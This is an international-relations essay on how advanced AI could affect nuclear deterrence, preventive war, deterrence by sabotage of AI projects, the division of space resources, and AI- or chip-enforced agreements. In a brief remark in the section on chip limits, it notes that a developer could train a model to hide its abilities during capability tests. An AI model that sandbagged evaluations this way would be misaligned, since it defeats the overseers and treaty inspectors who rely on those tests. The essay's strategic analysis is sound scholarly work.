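*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by making the oceans "transparent" and exposing submarines, by locating mobile launchers, or by producing a missile defence that stops retaliation. It also describes a lesser advantage, which it calls subnuclear dominance, in which a state could cripple a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but could not stop its nuclear missiles. The paper doesn't show how any of these weapons would work, so it identifies dangers to investigate but gives little evidence of how likely they are.

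Submarines are hard to find because water blocks radar and light, and they are easy to lose once found. A submarine moving at five knots could, a day after it was last detected, be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres of sea, an area larger than Greece. An attacker would have to track every submarine continuously and be ready to sink them all at once. AI could help by detecting faint signals in noisy data from many sensors, and by designing and operating large numbers of underwater drones. In 2020 a group at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent to sensors by the 2050s, even allowing for improvements in concealment. Rapid AI progress could make this happen sooner, but an attacker would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the sea.

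Mobile launchers pose a similar problem over a shorter time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's half-hour flight could end up anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Constant satellite tracking would shrink that area if the attacker could redirect its missile in flight. Tunnels, cloud and decoys would enlarge it again, and the defender could shoot at the satellites.

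Missile defence looks more difficult still. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 2025 that most of the hard problems in defending the United States against even a few North Korean missiles would probably remain unsolved for at least fifteen years. The panel did not assume an intelligence explosion, so its forecast is of little use for predicting what would happen if research ran ten times as fast. But some obstacles would remain even if research sped up. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so a state needs a very large number of them to have a few near a launch site at any moment.

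How well a nuclear force deters conquest depends heavily on its size and variety. Russia has several hundred launchers on land, at sea and in the air. Britain relies on submarines alone and usually has one on patrol, so an attacker that could follow that submarine and hit the others in port might disarm it. Fearon's argument applies to states with well-prepared forces, and some existing nuclear states might have to spend a lot to keep theirs well prepared. Rendall and colleagues mention a cheaper and more dangerous response. A state that was falling behind might let an automated system launch its weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" was meant to do if an attack killed the leadership. Automation would make retaliation more certain but could also start a nuclear war by mistake.

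### How much risk would a conqueror accept?

The gains and costs can be compared in a simple formula. Conquest pays only if

G > C + qL

where G is the total gain, C is the cost of the war and the occupation, q is the chance of nuclear retaliation and L is the loss if retaliation comes. All except q are in years of the attacker's output.

Suppose the victim's economy is a quarter the size of the attacker's, and the attacker can extract a quarter of the victim's output each year, roughly the share Germany took from France. The attacker would then gain about 6 per cent of its own output a year, or 0.6 of a year's output over a decade. Suppose also that the war and occupation would cost the attacker 0.2 of a year's output, and that nuclear retaliation would cost it 20 years of output.

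| Chance of retaliation (q) | Expected nuclear loss (qL) | Net gain from conquest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| 5% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | +0.38 |

If the nuclear risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss from it alone is a year's output, which is more than the whole gain. The attacker breaks even at a risk of 2 per cent. AI could raise that threshold by making captured wealth easier to use. If the conqueror could take three-quarters of the victim's output instead of a quarter, G would be about 1.9, and the attacker would gain at any risk below about 8 per cent. Cheaper armies would make less difference, since reducing C from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the original threshold only to 2.75 per cent.

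An attacker would also have to trust its estimate of q. Suppose an AI system estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent, but the leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system's plan has a serious flaw, which would raise the risk to 50 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5 per cent, and conquest is no longer worthwhile. Such doubts would be hard to remove because nobody can test a disarming strike, and they affect the overall risk more than improvements to the plan do.

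L could also fall if a good but imperfect defence let only one warhead through. New York and its suburbs produce about 8 per cent of American output, so losing them for 20 years would cost about 1.6 years of national output. At a 5 per cent risk, the expected loss would be only 0.08 years of output, and conquest would be worthwhile under the formula. But output is a poor measure of such a loss. Millions of people would die, and no government has yet been willing to risk one of its largest cities for economic gain.

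The chance of retaliation also depends on what the attacker wants. A government about to be overthrown has little left to lose, but it would be irrational for one that has lost a border district to start a nuclear war over it. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized more than 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for over half a year without provoking a nuclear strike. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win the auction even if the other is much richer. A dominant state might therefore take a disputed island or valley from a nuclear rival, but would have great difficulty taking the capital.

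### When the weaker state has nuclear weapons

Nuclear states with very unequal economies already coexist. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, a wider gap than the hundredfold one in Sytsma's simulations. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons aren't the only deterrent. An invasion would also endanger Seoul and might bring in China. Still, the example suggests that a state can survive without keeping up with its rival's output.

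A gap in technology would be more dangerous than a gap in output. If AI made technology advance ten times faster than before, a state two years behind would have to hide its submarines from sensors that would once have taken twenty years to develop. New submarines take many years to design and build, so the weaker state would need quicker measures, such as more decoys and mobile launchers. It would have to start on these before it knew which of its weapons had become easy to find. Espionage, the ordinary spread of technology, and access to good but not leading AI would all help it.

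Safety from invasion would not give the weaker state much influence over anything else. The stronger state could take most of the world's trade, set technical standards and claim resources in space without touching the weaker state's territory. It could also try the kind of cyber coercion Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Fearon replies that a nuclear state can answer a threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. That seems convincing if the threat is to shut down the whole power grid, but it is weaker against a long series of smaller demands, none of which is worth a war.

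### When it has none

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which leaves more than 180 members of the United Nations without them. For these countries, the nuclear term drops out of the formula unless a nuclear-armed ally protects them. With the same invented figures, an attacker would gain 0.6 from conquest and lose 0.2 in the war. To be safe, these countries would need to reduce the attacker's gain, increase its losses, or have a protector.

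AI might make conquest harder. Fearon guesses that it would favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to find and hit. Drones have helped Ukraine stop Russian advances in this way. But drones also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, because it had adopted them earlier than its opponents. A small country facing a state that is years ahead in AI would be more like those opponents than like Ukraine, unless someone sold it comparable weapons.

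A nuclear ally can also deter an attacker, though probably less than the weaker state's own nuclear weapons would. If the attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the ally would retaliate with nuclear weapons, the expected loss is 0.2, which halves the gain from conquest but still leaves the attacker better off. The ally would also have to risk its own cities for another country, and it may be less willing to do so once machines at home produce what it used to import from that country. It can strengthen the deterrent by stationing troops there, because an attacker would then have to kill them.

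Some countries would probably respond by building nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Germany already have the industry to do so, and Fearon thinks AGI might make the technology accessible to more states. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine had never had a working deterrent, but other governments have still taken the case as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons.

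## Would a rapid shift in power cause a war?

A declining state may go to war because it expects to be weaker later, as Copeland argued. Scholars call this preventive war, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. But a shift in power alone does not explain war, because the two sides could agree on new terms instead.

### Why states fail to make a deal

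Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. Each expects to get 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that most explanations of war leave out why the two sides fail to reach such a deal. A government's expectation of gaining from war is not enough to explain why it fought, because a deal could have given it more.

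Fearon found two convincing answers, one of which is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. In 1904 Russia refused to make concessions to Japan because it thought Japan was too weak to win. The Japanese had good intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had said so, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it.

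AI could make this problem worse. If a state found a way into its rival's command network, it could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which the rival would then fix. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will later be able to profit by breaking it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it became more willing to fight as it learned what they were. Better information would not have prevented war, because Britain would not accept what Hitler wanted.

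Neither answer lets us predict particular wars. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis led to war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A declining state's choice

A small model based on Fearon's shows when a declining state would attack. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as control of a region. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p₁, and a war in any later year with a lower probability, p₂. The winner keeps everything for good, and each side loses c by fighting. A benefit a year away is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, so owning the whole region forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ).

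| Choice | What the declining state can expect |
|---|---|
| Attack now | p₁/(1 − δ) − c |
| Wait | at most 1 + δ[p₂/(1 − δ) − c] |

The 1 in the second row is the most that the rising state can offer this year, which is the whole region. The rest is what the declining state can expect afterwards. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can get without a war, and that leaves the declining state with only what it could then get by fighting. Attacking is better than waiting if

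p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the declining state now has an even chance of winning, whether war breaks out depends on how far that chance falls.

| Chance of winning next year (p₂) | p₁ − δp₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.095 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | War |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | War |

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.45, the rising state can prevent war by giving it 85 per cent of the region this year and 35 per cent in later years. That offer is worth 4 to the declining state, the same as attacking. If the chance falls to 0.10, the rising state can give up the whole region this year but will take it all back next year. The declining state then attacks, because waiting is worth only 1.

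Both states would do better with a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, than with the war, from which each expects only 4. But the rising state cannot commit to an equal split, because no court or police force will make it keep its promise once it is stronger.

The speed of the decline matters more than its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in ten equal yearly steps, the condition for war would never hold, because each year's loss would be small enough for the rising state to make up for it.

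### How fast is too fast?

Powell proved more generally that war follows if power shifts by more than the amount that peace would save. The shift is what the rising state could secure by fighting next year, discounted by δ, minus what it could secure by fighting today. If this is more than what the states would together lose in a war, no promise the rising state would keep can prevent an attack.

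In the example, the earlier condition is met if the declining state's chance of winning falls to about 0.43, but Powell's is met only if it falls below about 0.23. In the earlier model, the rising state can dictate terms after the shift, while under Powell's condition it may settle for no more than it could get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to between those two figures, peace depends on how hard the rising state will bargain later. A declining state has less reason to attack if it will still control something its rival needs, such as the machines that print chips.

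The same logic covers wars that start because striking first is an advantage. Suppose a state would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first but only 30 per cent if its rival did, and each side's losses from war would equal 15 per cent of the value of what they are disputing. Each would then need at least 55 per cent of that value to have no reason to attack, so no division could satisfy both. Cyberweapons that work only by surprise could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders did not think an attack was inevitable whatever settlement they reached. He thinks it makes other disputes harder to resolve.

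Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, when keeping the peace becomes too expensive. If two equal states each had to spend 0.15 a year on arms forever, peace would be worth 3.5 to each, less than the 4 each expects from a war. An AI race that took a large share of national output every year indefinitely might have the same effect.

With these numbers, ordinary economic growth would probably shift power too slowly to meet the condition for preventive war. If the chance of winning matched each state's share of output, two equal economies growing at 30 and 20 per cent a year would shift it by about 2 points in the first year, compared with the 7 or so that lead to war. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, the follower's share does fall by 7 points in one year, from 14 to 7 per cent, but by then the follower is too weak to gain much by fighting. A more patient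 government would go to war over a smaller shift. If δ were 0.97, a first-year fall of 2 points would be enough.

A sudden military breakthrough would be much more dangerous than growth, especially if it let a state disarm its rival. The main restraint would then be the damage a state expected to suffer in a war, c. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, waiting is worth 1 and attacking is worth 5 − c, so it gains by attacking only if c is below 4. The condition above overstates the danger when c is high, because a weakened state would give up the whole region rather than fight a war worth less than nothing. If an attack were certain to lead to an all-out nuclear war, with c at 20, the state would not attack. But a limited strike with a one-in-ten chance of leading to such a war has an expected c of about 2, which is low enough for the state to gain by attacking.

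All these probabilities are a leader's beliefs. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that peace depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Suppose a leader is unsure whether a rival's project will cut his own chance of winning to 0.1 or leave it at 0.5. He would attack if he thought the project's chance of success was above about 17 per cent with c at 1, or above about 44 per cent with c at 3. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, as Fearon argues it probably is, a government that feared one could still start a war.

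### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from making a bid for dominance. A state that races to build superintelligence may lose control of it or use it against everyone else. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so they would damage the project before it was finished. They could secretly corrupt a model's training or attack the data centres, with missiles if necessary. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claims that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

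For this to work, a government would have to know when a rival was close to success. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a new training method. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. An intelligence agency might detect 80 per cent of these cases but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. About 70 per cent of its alarms would then be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects, but if it waited for proof it might act too late.

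States would also struggle to define what justifies an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company may train a dangerous model with the same building, chips and staff it used for its last commercial one. If capabilities grow gradually, each step looks too small to fight over. Rivals would be tempted to keep testing a vague threshold, but a strict one could rule out work that every large economy is already doing.

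Sabotage might also only delay a project, since developers can keep copies of their models and rebuild elsewhere. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. In the model, suppose a state now has half of the region and a rival's project would leave it with nothing from next year. Stopping the project for good would be worth 4.5 to the state, so it could accept up to about a 22 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which it would lose 20. Delaying the project by two years would be worth only about 0.86, so the state could accept a risk of up to about 4 per cent.

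Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence by sabotage would need care, and they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities. Remote sites would reduce deaths in an attack, but they would also make an attack easier to order. Mueller discusses hardening and concealing facilities as one way to avert attacks on AI projects. Any state that did this well would weaken the mutual vulnerability that deterrence by sabotage depends on. He also points out that a threat to retaliate is hard to make credible when nobody can be sure who carried out a covert attack.

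The title of Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 reply to the proposal, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", seems right if "work" means deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do. The threat of sabotage could still make governments more cautious, because a state planning a secret race cannot rule out that its rivals will notice and act.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans have called for a government programme to reach superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify such a race also undermine the case for it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China understands this, it has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.

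They see only three ways out. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, but a project that large would be visible from its use of energy, chips and researchers. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes little difference to the argument, because the race gains the United States little if Chinese spies can steal the results, and China has more reason to use force if they cannot. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might attack with only cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the losing states regularly fought the leader. Players' behaviour in a game is weak evidence of what governments would do with their own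 cities at risk.

The assumptions behind a race also make it dangerous, but the argument does not establish that they are true. If superintelligence arrived gradually, or could not overcome nuclear deterrence, governments would have less to gain by racing and less reason to attack. They could also be confident enough in the advantage superintelligence would bring to fund a race, but not enough to risk a nuclear war.

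Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two, and if racing alone were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. The hopeful conclusion that states will hold back therefore depends on winning being worth much less than mutual restraint, and people who favour a race deny that it is.

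They also give an example of how fear can outweigh this preference. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own project would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they do not. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will race.

### Would governments really attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rapid shift in power would cause a war. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether a cyberattack could stop a large AI programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over work that looks harmless, citing a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.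 They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The history of nuclear weapons supports these doubts. Acquiring the bomb shifted power as much and as suddenly as anything before it, and rivals often considered preventing it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, but none of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

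Rendall and colleagues say the main exception would be an intelligence explosion that the other side could see happening. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This fits the model, in which a leader's belief that the shift is real can by itself determine whether there is a war. Disbelief may therefore be keeping the peace at present, but a convincing demonstration could quickly change leaders' minds.

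### A long wait or a fast race?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagree about whether slow or fast progress would be more dangerous. Kreps fears a long period in which everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close a rival is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If progress were faster and governments could observe it, they would have less time and less reason to misjudge each other. AGI might then help by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

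Brundage fears the speed of the change itself. He argues that companies already cut corners on safety to get ahead of competitors, and that governments will do the same as AI moves into military use. He also warns that a state would feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Kreps and Brundage are partly describing different futures. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A 1 per cent yearly risk of war adds up to about 18 per cent over 20 years. A three-year race would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 6.5 per cent.

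The model of preventive war supports Brundage's view on speed, because a fast shift leaves the rising state less time to compensate its rival. Kreps's argument is mostly about private information, which openness would reduce. But openness does not solve a commitment problem, and could make one worse. If a government could see clearly that its rival would have a decisive advantage in six months, it would lose the doubt that had kept it from attacking. Openness is safest when it shows that neither side is close to such an advantage.

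### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A war between great powers could also begin as a conflict between other parties that draws them in. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI and war has neglected this route. They treat the risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often their involvement escalates, and how often they fail to de-escalate. In 2024, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

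Kempkey and colleagues discuss three current dangers. Chinese ships confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. At least six outside states support one side or the other in Sudan's civil war. India and Pakistan have rival great-power backers. They describe this rivalry as new, but the Soviet Union backed India in the war of 1971, while the United States leaned towards Pakistan and sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal.

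One objection is that the Cold War produced dozens of such conflicts and none led to a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was real and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. Luck could also explain part of this record, and part of the Cold War peace in general. If each of 40 such conflicts had a 2 per cent chance of causing a superpower war, the chance of escaping all 40 would still have been about 45 per cent.

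AI could weaken the habits that kept these conflicts contained. Leaders in the Cold War usually had hours to decide, and they could often restrain or disown the forces they supported. An autonomous weapon might hit a great power's ship by mistake, and fake videos might convince each side that the other had ordered the attack. If governments now contain 99 of every 100 dangerous confrontations and AI reduces that to 97, the risk that one escalates triples. But AI could also improve early warning and communication. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that the risk will rise than that it will rise by much, and they did not estimate the risk of great-power war that starts in other ways.

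### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would begin between China and a much smaller neighbour, but it could quickly bring in the United States. The United States has neither promised to defend the island nor ruled it out, so China has to guess how much it would risk. The United States has to guess the same about China, and both governments have reasons to sound more determined than they are.

The AI race gives China another motive to act against Taiwan. A blockade of the island would cut off chips that American AI companies need and China already cannot buy freely, so it could slow the American programme without a strike on American soil. It would also look less reckless than bombing an American data centre, and other governments could not easily tell whether China was pursuing its old claim to the island or trying to stop a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over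 Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Compromise over Taiwan is difficult because the island is itself a source of power. Powell's article describes Fearon's surprising result that states in such disputes can avoid war through a series of concessions, even though each one weakens the side that makes it, if each shifts power only slightly. Powell shows that this does not work if one concession would cause a sudden jump in military strength. Control of Taiwan would give China's navy ports on the deep waters of the western Pacific and would deny the United States its main source of advanced chips, whether or not the factories survived. These advantages seem hard to divide into small concessions.

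China also has reasons to wait. Its navy is growing and its chipmakers are catching up, and a state that expects to be stronger later has little reason to fight now. That calculation would change if Beijing believed the American lead in AI was about to become decisive. The new chip factories in Arizona could also give China a reason to act sooner. As they expand, a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to do that damage would have to act while the United States still needed the island's chips.

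## Could states make a division of power last?

A declining state would have less reason to attack if it could settle the division of power with its rival and trust that the settlement would hold. Governments have often made such settlements but have rarely kept them for more than a few decades. AI could change this if growth reached physical limits, after which no state could outgrow another, or if machines enforced agreements that governments would otherwise break.

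### When technology stops improving

A technological lead lasts only while there is more to discover. If every state eventually has the best solar panels, chips and robots that physics allows, each state's output will depend on how much energy and material it controls.

The final shares on Earth could be out of line with population, because a state's land area is a rough guide to how much sunlight it can collect. Russia has about 11 per cent of the world's land, China and the United States a little over 6 per cent each, Australia 5 per cent and India 2 per cent. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but it could collect less than half as much sunlight as Australia. It would need nuclear power or foreign energy to make up the difference. Russia would collect less than its area suggests, because much of it lies far to the north.

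At present growth rates, this limit is far away. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 170,000 trillion watts. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 300 years, or in about 13 years if it doubled every year.

### Who gets the rest of the sun's energy?

In his Forethought essay, Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A state that collected the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. What states own on Earth would then hardly matter, and their shares of total output would depend on how resources in space were divided.

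Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of output on Earth and everyone else produces 40 per cent. The table gives the leader's share of all output once states also use resources in space.

| How states divide space | Space adds 10 times Earth's output | Space adds a billion times Earth's output |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to output on Earth | 60% | 60% |
| The leader takes 90 per cent | 87% | 90% |
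| The leader takes everything | 96% | Almost 100% |

If states claim resources beyond Earth in proportion to the size of their economies, they all become richer and their shares of the total stay the same. If the leading state claims all of those resources, the others keep everything they had on Earth but end up with less than a billionth of the total.

The result depends on when states divide space, as well as on the rule they use. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, the leader's share of output rises from 60 per cent to 93 per cent in 16 years, then falls to 50 per cent once the follower catches up. Dividing space in proportion to output would give the leader 93 per cent of it in year 16, but only half if the two waited until the follower had caught up. Davidson thinks a leader could use space to make a temporary lead permanent, even if it took only its proportional share.

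He is unsure whether the leader could take more than that. A head start would help if machines in space could build copies of themselves. If they doubled in number every year, a state that arrived three years before its rival would have eight times as many machines, or 89 per cent of the total. If they doubled every month, a lead of six months would give it more than 98 per cent.

Other states would probably see this coming. They could threaten the leader's launch sites, or destroy its first few collectors before they multiplied. Davidson suggests the leader might calm them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. But a promise to leave a country's territory alone would not give that country a share of the sun's energy. The country's nuclear weapons would not help much either, since a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant asteroid is hard to believe.

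The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China, Russia and India have all joined, limits such claims only in part. It lets every state explore and use space, but no state may appropriate the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

The treaty does not settle who owns a metal once someone has mined it. A 2015 American law gives US citizens ownership of what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The treaty also does not mention collecting sunlight. A state that surrounded the sun with solar panels could argue that it had claimed no territory, even though it had blocked everyone else's sunlight. States must show "due regard" for one another's interests, but no court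 can make them do so, and any of them can leave the treaty on a year's notice. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Why earlier balances broke down

Uneven growth has upset many divisions of power. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 8.5 to 15 per cent and America's from 15 to 32. A treaty could have kept the great powers' relative strength constant over those years only by holding back German and American industry.

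Agreements also depend on the people who make them. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, kept Russia from allying with France partly through a secret treaty. After Emperor Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890, Bismarck's successors let the treaty lapse, and by 1894 Russia and France were allies.

New technology can make an agreement irrelevant. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an unusually exact attempt to fix a division of power, limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. It also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers or submarines, so the countries competed in building those instead. Japan came to resent its lower share, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits after 1936. In the Second World War, aircraft and submarines did much of the fighting that the treaty's negotiators had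 expected battleships to do.

### Agreements kept by machines

AI might weaken all three of these causes of change. In a 2022 essay on AGI and lock-in, in which a feature of the world becomes so stable that later events are very unlikely to change it, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for an extremely long time. A human government passes its aims on to successors who may reinterpret or abandon them, but an AI system could store its instructions exactly, and states could consult the same system centuries later about what a treaty meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought such an institution could last for millions of years or longer if most of the world's military and economic powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

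Copying makes such long periods conceivable. Suppose a stored set of instructions has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy would have a 63 per cent chance of being corrupted within a century. If the system kept five copies, compared them every year and restored any that disagreed with the majority, the instructions would be lost only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1 per cent over a century. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a hacker who found a flaw in one would probably try it on all of them.

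The philosopher William MacAskill made a related argument in a 2025 essay on persistent path dependence, in which the effects of an early event never fade. He added that leaders might live indefinitely, and that people could choose the values of the generations after them. Once technology neared its limits, no new invention would upset the balance. If distant star systems were also easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first might hold them forever.

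These arguments make a stronger case that a lasting order is possible than that anyone would manage to build one. An AI system can preserve an agreement's wording without settling what it means in a new situation. Guardians of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, would have had to decide whether a bomber counted as a kind of battleship, and each member would have wanted a different answer. The system would also have to do what its designers intended, which developers cannot yet guarantee even for much weaker AI.

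Small risks also add up over long periods. An institution with a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse is more likely than not to collapse within 70 years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk below 0.007 per cent.

Permanence could make agreement harder to reach. Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over a settlement when they expect to live with it for longer. A government might accept 45 per cent of what is in dispute for ten years, but refuse the same share if it were permanent. Lock-in would also preserve a division even if it were unjust, so states that were behind at the time would have good reason to resist it.

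### Limits built into chips

States could enforce an agreement by building its limits into the chips that run AI. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a security processor to each advanced AI chip and sealing both in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify what the owner had done with the chip, for example that they had not used it to train a model above a certain size. In a stricter version, the chip would not run forbidden computations, and it would accept new rules only if all or most member states had signed them with cryptographic keys.

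Such chips might support two kinds of promise. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no state could get too far ahead of the others in AI. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep advancing but would not develop technology that threatened other states' independence, such as a way to disarm their nuclear forces. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which require them to give up less. A state that is behind has reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee early, because it might be too weak to bargain by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

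Capping the computing power that states use to train AI may be the most practical way to keep a balance. But researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same amount, and the state with more chips could use more of them for that research. A cap on what models can do would deal with this, but a developer could train a model to hide its abilities during tests. States could instead share their best models, or each bloc could have the power to switch off much of the other's AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie compare this power to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but without the need for physical attacks. They do not expect states to use it often. It would mainly give the weaker side a way to make the leader slow down or share.

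#### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would watch the factories, track the chips and take some apart. If they examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 secretly altered chips, over 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000, but only about 10 per cent for a batch of 100. Such sampling would be good enough against a state that needed huge numbers of chips to train a forbidden model, but much weaker against theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to copy a model out of the system.

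If rival blocs didn't trust each other's designs, each could make its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also have to find and register large stocks of older chips, because those would have no such processor.

A state with its own chip factories could defect by secretly making ordinary chips, or by reporting some chips as missing and moving them to a hidden data centre. Under the stricter version, its best chance might be to find a software flaw that freed its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. That would be harder than breaking an agreement that relied on inspection alone, but the reward would be greater because the rival could not respond at once.

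#### What a defector could gain

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to judge whether defection would be worthwhile. They give each side a value of 1 for keeping the agreement and 0 for losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. V is the value of winning, r is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. A state gains by defecting if

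V × (1 − r) × w > 1

The table shows how high w has to be.

| Value of winning (V) | Risk of catastrophe (r) | Defection pays if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
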